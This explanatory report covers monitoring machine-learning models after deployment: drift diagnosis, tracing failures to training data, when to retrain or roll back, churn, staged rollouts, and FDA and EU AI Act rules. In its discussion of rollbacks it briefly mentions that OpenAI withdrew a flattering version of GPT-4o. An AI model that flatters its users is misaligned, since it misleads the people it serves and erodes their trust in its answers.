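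A broken data feed can look like concept drift even when the real relation between inputs and answers is stable. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A join, which combines records from two tables, fails and records zero activity for half of the subscribers. Many of them are still listening and are unlikely to leave, so zero activity in the model's data suddenly becomes a weaker sign that someone is about to cancel.

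The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score under different assumptions about the cause. The F1 score combines two measures of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error in the estimates.

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming subscribers changed | Assuming the feed changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
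| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Assuming the wrong cause was worse than assuming that performance had not changed. It can also lead to the wrong repair. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that retraining after a data fault fits the model to the corrupted data.

Keeping records can prevent this mistake. For each prediction, the operator can store whether every join succeeded, how old the data were and which version of the software calculated the features. If the operator also stores some raw inputs with their features, it can check whether the same input now produces a different value.

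A large fault may do little damage. Leest and colleagues simulated five faults over twelve weeks of the subscription data. In week 6, the join failed for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. Correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped most. Their method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled for reasons the researchers did not establish.

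For systems with many steps, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing the path from the outside world to the final decision. At the mast, the path would run from people's phone use to the base station's counters, the fifteen-minute loads and the controller's output. The engineer looks for a step whose output has changed although its inputs have not. If even the raw counters have changed, the engineer looks for outside causes, such as new buildings or events. The proposal, which the paper does not test, allows the result "cannot determine" when no known fault or outside event explains the change. This option is useful because an engineer may otherwise blame concept drift for lack of another explanation.

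### Tracing failures to the training data

If a model has failed in the same slice since launch, the engineer has to look at what it learned. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that learn from demonstrations, using influence functions. These estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it.

1. **Run the policy.** The researchers record a set of test runs and give each a result R, which is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure.
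2. **Trace the actions.** For each demonstration, the program estimates how much extra weight on it would raise or lower the probability of the actions in each run.
3. **Score the demonstrations.** The program multiplies these effects by R and averages them over the runs. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a low score.
4. **Change the training data.** The researchers remove demonstrations with low scores, or add new ones with high scores, and retrain the policy.

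In one experiment, a robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background. The policy learned this spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in training but does not determine it. In tests against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of runs.

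CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84% of runs. Each policy had only 25 runs, so each success rate is uncertain by up to about 20 points, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the original and retrained policies.

The policy selected the wrong movement because of the background, but an older method, which trains classifiers to separate successful runs from failed ones, seems to have identified the stacked book as the cause. A search for weak slices could lead to the same mistake, because the failures occurred when a book lay on top.

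Tracing can also help when the world changes in a way the robot cannot see. In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up and placing it closer first. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The scene looked the same, so a monitor that compared camera images would have detected no drift. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the rebalanced data succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

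The scores became stable after 25 to 50 runs on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy. The method scores each demonstration separately, so it can miss the combined effects of several demonstrations.

CUPID identifies influential demonstrations but does not explain what they have in common. A person still has to notice the white background, which was easier here because the researchers had put the cue there themselves. An engineer who suspects such a cue can test it by changing only the background. If the robot then switches from a horizontal pull to a vertical one, the policy is relying on the background.

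## When should an alarm lead to retraining, and when to something else?

Retraining in response to an alarm helps only when recent data contain something the model has not yet learned. It cannot repair a broken sensor or correct a badly chosen objective, so the operator should choose a response that suits the cause of the alarm.

| What has gone wrong | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs have drifted but errors have not risen | Keep counting errors | A new model would cost money and could be worse |
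| The data feed is broken | Repair the feed | Retraining would fit the model to faulty data |
| Nobody knows whether errors have risen | Label a random sample | The result shows whether anything needs fixing |
| The model fails in one recognisable kind of case | Hand those cases to a person | The model can still handle the rest |
| Decisions may be unsafe and the cause is unknown | Use a simpler fallback | Engineers gain time to find the cause |
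| Errors rose straight after a new release | Roll back | The earlier version worked under the same conditions |
| The right answers or the mix of cases have changed | Retrain on new data | Recent data contain the new pattern |
| The model accurately predicts the wrong thing | Redesign the objective | More data of the same kind would teach the same bias |

An operator may need several of these in turn. At the stadium, the operator could return to the old sleep and wake-up thresholds on match evenings, collect labels for a few weeks, and then retrain the controller with the fixture list as an input.

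### Responses that leave the model alone

Labeling cases is often the cheapest next step. If the error rate is 10%, a labeled random sample of 400 cases estimates it to within about three percentage points. Cases that triggered a model assertion may be more useful for retraining, but they do not show how often the model is wrong overall.

Handing a case to a person is worthwhile if

cost of a review < cost of an error × (model's error rate − person's error rate)

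Suppose an error costs $1, and on match evenings the model is wrong in 30% of cases and a person would be wrong in 5%. A review is then worth at most 25 cents, so paying an engineer to decide every quarter-hour would make no sense. If an error cost $1,000, as it might in a hospital, a review would be worth up to $250. The person's error rate matters too, as Waymo found when a remote assistant misjudged a school bus.

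When a controller acts within seconds, a person may be too slow to intervene. Belter and Głąbowski describe the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler safety controller takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. The simpler controller must not depend on whatever caused the alarm. If the load counters at the mast fail, a controller using the old thresholds will get the same wrong numbers as the learned one, so the safe fallback is to keep the cell on. This uses more electricity, but if the counters are working, it lets the operator record how much data people want to use, which is missing from the log while the cell sleeps.

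Sometimes the only option is to stop using the model. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review of medical AI, mentions a widely used sepsis alert that hospitals had to switch off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the changing mix of patients.

A rollback suits a fault introduced by a new release, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is less useful after a change in the world, because the earlier model was trained on even older data. Engineers also have to restore the matching data-processing code. If the new code gives load as a fraction and the earlier model was trained on percentages, the model will treat a full cell as 1% loaded.

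### When does retraining pay for itself?

Even when retraining would improve the model, the improvement may be worth less than it costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one formula. If c is the cost of one retraining, R the number of retrainings, e the cost of an error and N the number of predictions in each period, then

total cost = c · R + e · N · (sum of the error rates in all periods)

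Dividing by e · N gives a simpler version, in which the only price is α = c/(e · N):

total cost / (e · N) = α · R + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a week, each error costs $1 and each retraining costs $2,000. An improvement of two percentage points prevents 200 errors a week, which saves $200, so the retraining pays for itself in ten weeks. Here α is 0.2, so the weekly improvements must add up to 20 percentage points to cover the retraining cost.

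This assumes the improvement lasts. If the new model's advantage shrinks by a tenth each week, the weekly savings are $200, then $180, then $162, and the total approaches $2,000 but never reaches it. If the old model would have kept getting worse, the advantage grows and the retraining pays for itself sooner.

When errors grow steadily, the same formula gives a sensible schedule. Suppose retraining restores the original error rate, which then rises by g each week. Retraining every k weeks costs α/k a week on average, and the extra errors cost about g · k/2. The total is lowest when

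k = √(2α/g)

With α = 0.2 and an error rate that rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, the best retraining interval, k, is about 14 weeks. At that interval, retraining and extra errors each cost about $141 a week. If errors rose four times as fast, the best interval would be half as long.

Automatically retraining after every drift alarm is expensive because each retraining requires collecting data, testing the new model and deploying it, as well as computing time. In this example, a monitor with a 5% daily false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and retraining after all of them would cost $36,000.

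Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If models trained in successive periods never differ by more than L in error rate on the same data, the best schedule over T periods includes at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With a retraining cost of α = 0.2 and L = 1 percentage point, the limit over five weeks is 0.5, so the operator should not retrain at all. But the limit is loose. Over seven weeks it allows two retrainings, although even one would cost 20 percentage points and save at most 16 in total.

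### Forecasting the benefit

The formula requires future error rates, including those of models not yet trained. Regol and colleagues estimate these rates with a method called the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF).

1. **Collect.** The program tests each past model on the data from its own period and every later one. Eight successive models and datasets give 36 error rates.
2. **Forecast.** A linear regression predicts future error rates from the date of a model's training data, the date of its use, the time between the two and measures of drift. The program also estimates how uncertain each forecast is.
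3. **Compare.** The program calculates the total cost up to the end of the planning period, with and without retraining now. It recommends retraining if this lowers the 95th percentile of the total cost, a level that the cost has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

The researchers compared UPF with CARA, which Mahadevan and Mathioudakis published in 2024. CARA also weighs the cost of retraining against the losses from keeping an outdated model. It estimates how well the old model will do on new data, then uses stored data to find the best rule for when to retrain. One version retrains when estimated performance falls below a threshold, another when estimated losses reach a set total, and a third at regular intervals. The estimates assume the data distribution is almost stable and the task stays equally difficult.

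The comparison also included three drift detectors, each at two sensitivity levels, which triggered retraining whenever they detected a change, regardless of the retraining cost. The researchers averaged each approach's cost over a range of values of α, from free retraining to retraining too costly to ever be worthwhile. The table shows how far each average was above that of the lowest-cost schedule possible, which requires perfect knowledge of the future. For CARA and the drift detectors, it uses the version that did best on each dataset.

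| Dataset | UPF | Best CARA version | Best drift trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 6.5% | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| Artificial data, covariate shift | 2.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Artificial data, concept drift | 6.5% | 15.8% | 20.1% |
| Flight delays | 2.5% | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| Fake restaurant and hotel reviews | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Video game reviews | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | 22% | 50% | 50% |

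UPF did best on six of the seven datasets, not all seven as the paper's abstract suggests. CARA was slightly better on flight delays, and the choice of method hardly mattered on the two review datasets. UPF's largest gain was on wildlife photographs, but that result comes from only three trials, compared with ten for each other dataset.

The results for electricity prices show how the methods respond to the cost of retraining, α. At α = 0.1, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average and UPF 2.5 times. CARA's main version retrained only 0.3 times and did worse than ADWIN. At α = 0.9, the best schedule and CARA never retrained, UPF almost never did, and ADWIN still retrained about once. CARA's cost should therefore have equalled that of the best schedule, but the paper gives 2.78 for CARA and 2.68 for the best schedule. UPF's cost was 2.69, so its apparent advantage over CARA at this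 α may not be real.

UPF suits gradual change that resembles past change. Before the first match at the stadium, no past model's record would contain a similar jump in errors, so the operator would still need an error monitor for sudden failures. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. An outage at the mast does more harm than a missed chance to save energy, so the operator would have to use the average harm of the errors in each period instead of the error rate.

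### Triggered updates in hospitals and mobile networks

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested updating a model when drift was detected, using records from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on admissions from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. Each day, a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compared the model's outputs for the last 14 days with those for earlier patients.

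Updates triggered by this test improved performance more than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings included a significance level of 1%, tests on 1,000 patient records and training data from the previous 60 days, which allowed time for the outcomes to arrive. The researchers appear to have chosen these settings on the same 18 months of data used for the comparison, so a hospital setting them in advance might see a smaller benefit. The main text also omits how many updates each strategy needed, so readers cannot tell from it whether triggers saved money.

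Subasri and colleagues report that the triggered updates raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a model that was never updated. This figure is hard to believe. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, so a gain of 0.44 would mean the old model scored no more than 0.56. But Subasri and colleagues also report AUROC values of 0.75 to 0.87 for their model in five diagnostic groups, using test data from 2019 and 2020. Nguyen and colleagues studied a similar model, also at seven hospitals, and found that its performance barely fell during the pandemic. The updates may have helped, but the size of the gain needs checking.

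*ADORN* (Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns when to retrain models that forecast mobile traffic. The program sorts traffic into eight types by its mean and variance, with a separate neural network for each type. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for retraining when the forecast error is above 25% and for waiting when the error is below that. The researchers tested the program on eight traffic scenarios, presented in random order in each of 300 rounds.

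| Policy | Retrainings per round | Forecast error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain every time | 8 | 15–16% |
| Retrain at random | 4.1 on average | 18–19% |
| ADORN | 1–3 in later rounds | 17–18% |

ADORN therefore avoided at least five of the eight retrainings, and its forecast error was only about two percentage points higher. However, the researchers did not test a policy that never retrained, or the most obvious alternative, which is to retrain whenever the error passes 25%. The program measures the error before it decides, and under its reward rules this alternative would always earn the larger immediate reward. The experiment shows that constant retraining is wasteful, but not that an operator needs a learned policy to avoid it.

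### How retraining can make a model worse

When an alarm is raised, there may be too little new data for retraining. Suppose the share of quarter-hours in which a cell must stay on has risen from 20% to 30%. An engineer who discards the old data and estimates the share from 20 new cases will typically be wrong by about ten percentage points, which is no better than keeping the old figure of 20%. With 100 new cases, the typical error is less than five points. A model has to learn many such patterns at once, so it needs far more data. Until enough arrives, the engineer can combine old and new cases and give the new ones more weight.

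Retraining can amplify bias when the model's own mistakes have contaminated the labels in the new data. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives the example of a system that recommends employees for promotion. If the company promotes the people it recommends and then retrains it on those promotions, the system will become more and more confident in its original preferences. The same amplification can occur when a model labels its own training data. AESIA suggests that human resources staff decide some promotions without the system, so that the company has independent cases for training and comparison.

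A neural network that learns from new data can lose what it knew about older kinds of case, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Subasri and colleagues found that longer training during updates caused both forgetting and overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. They also further trained a model from several hospitals on data from community hospitals, and the more of this data they used, the worse the model did at academic hospitals.

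A controller retrained only on August's quiet traffic could fail in the same way when people return in September. Engineers can reduce the risk by mixing older cases into the new training data. ADORN's separate networks also help, because retraining the network for one type of traffic does not alter the other seven. But each network learns from fewer cases, and the program must assign new traffic to the right type.

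**Prediction churn.** A new model can be better overall and still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Milani Fard and colleagues define churn as the share of cases in which the old and new models give different answers. For a yes-or-no decision, every changed answer is either a correction or a new mistake, so

new mistakes = (churn − improvement in accuracy) / 2

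If churn is 8% and accuracy improves by two percentage points, the new model corrects 5% of cases and makes new mistakes on 3%. With 10,000 predictions a week, that means 500 corrections and 300 new mistakes. The new mistakes may do more harm than average accuracy reflects if staff have learned when to trust the old model, or if other software depends on its answers.

Some churn comes from the random values used to start training rather than from the new data. The tests on medical images showed that these values alone can make two copies of a model disagree. An engineer can measure this churn by training two copies on the same data from different starting values. Training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right can reduce churn, but if it imitates too closely, it will learn less from the new cases.

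Engineers can also use churn to compare two models with fewer labels, because only the cases where the models' answers differ can affect which is more accurate. Suppose an engineer labels a random 100 of these cases and finds that the new model is right in 62. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. At a churn rate of 8%, the engineer would have had to label about 1,250 cases from ordinary traffic to include 100 where the models differ.

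### Checks before a new model takes over

**Slice tests** compare the old and new models on the most important kinds of case. They are necessary because stable overall results can hide drift in vulnerable groups, as *TRIAGE* (2026) warns about medical AI. For example, when one of the Toronto hospitals began to run a common blood test for heart failure less often, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases.

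A slice needs enough cases for the test to rule out a high rate of dangerous mistakes. If the new model makes no such mistakes in 50 independent cases, its true rate could still be almost 6%. Lowering this upper limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a mistake. The engineer should also keep these cases out of the training data, or the new model may pass because it has memorised them.

**Shadow running** gives a new model live inputs and records its answers while the old model still makes the decisions. Engineers can measure churn, response times and software faults without putting anyone at risk. They can also count errors if the right answer does not depend on the decision, as with a diagnosis that a later test confirms.

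This check is weaker for a model that controls something. If the new controller recommends putting the cell to sleep but the old one keeps it on, the operator will not see how the 4G cells would have performed. Similarly, a robot policy in shadow mode is tested only in the situations that the old policy reaches. DAgger was designed to fill this gap in the data. For these systems, engineers can first try the new model in a simulation.

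Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks*, tested a related safeguard, which checks individual decisions before a network carries them out. In their simulation, up to 90 extra users joined one cell, and a model recommended moving some of them to the cell next door. Shortly before the likely move, the researchers cut the neighbouring cell's capacity to 60% of its original level, which had not happened in the model's training data. Without the check, the move relieved the crowded cell but made the neighbour unstable. With the check, a separate program first simulated the move using current measurements and blocked it if the neighbour's load would reach 85%. This prevented the instability, but the researchers tested only one scenario, and both the check and the network were simulated. A real check could miss effects that its simulation leaves out.

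**Staged rollout** uses the new model for a small random share of cases, then increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The operator should compare the two models over the same period, so that a holiday or a storm affects both. For neighbouring masts, it should assign whole areas to one model or the other, because users turned away by one cell will move to the next.

The first stage of a rollout is usually too small to reveal moderate harm quickly. Suppose the old model is wrong in 10% of cases and the new one in 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the operator needs between 300 and 400 labelled cases from the new model. With 10,000 predictions a week, collecting them would take more than three weeks if the new model handled 1% of predictions, and two or three days if it handled 10%. A 1% stage is therefore mainly useful for detecting crashes and very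 large errors. The operator should set the limits for a rollback in advance and include outcomes that the model was not trained to improve. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o showed the need to measure such outcomes separately.

### What the rules allow and require

In the US, retraining a medical device's model may require new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which manufacturers normally need for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance, including some kinds of retraining. Under the agency's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan can release a retrained model without a new application.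 For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the model still detects at least 95% of cancers. Even with a plan in place, the manufacturer must still decide whether retraining is the right response to a particular alarm.

In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime to check whether they still meet the Act's requirements. The effort must be proportionate to the risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the earlier plan for a mandatory monitoring template with a requirement that the European Commission publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

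The starting date for these monitoring duties is less clear than the dates for high-risk systems in general. The amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but not Article 72. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the monitoring duties as in force since that date for AI in certain regulated products. This is a policy tracker's unofficial interpretation, and under it providers would have to check their systems against requirements that do not yet apply.

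The Act will cover most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new requirements take effect. Providers may therefore have to decide whether retraining a model counts as a significant change. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which is similar to the FDA's plans.

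The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, advises mobile network operators to monitor both a model and its environment to decide whether the model needs an update. This advice appears in Recommendation Q.4081, *Methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning/artificial intelligence in future networks*, published in January 2026. The monitoring strategy depends on the use, the data and the needs of the business. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country makes them law.

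### How much of this has anyone tested in practice?

Operators have little evidence about which responses work in live systems. Of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, nine evaluated monitoring in live production, 24 tested an approach or tool offline or in controlled conditions, and 45 presented one with no formal evaluation. None covers an entire production system, from the incoming data to the effects on users. Most concentrate on the model's predictions, which makes it harder to trace a problem to its cause and choose the right response.

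The main experiments on when to retrain were all run offline. Regol and colleagues used stored and artificial datasets, Subasri and colleagues replayed old hospital records, and Subudhi and colleagues used recorded network traffic. In all three, a bad update only lowered a score. A live test would also show how long people take to investigate an alarm, how many labels arrive late or contain mistakes, and how often a new model has to be withdrawn.
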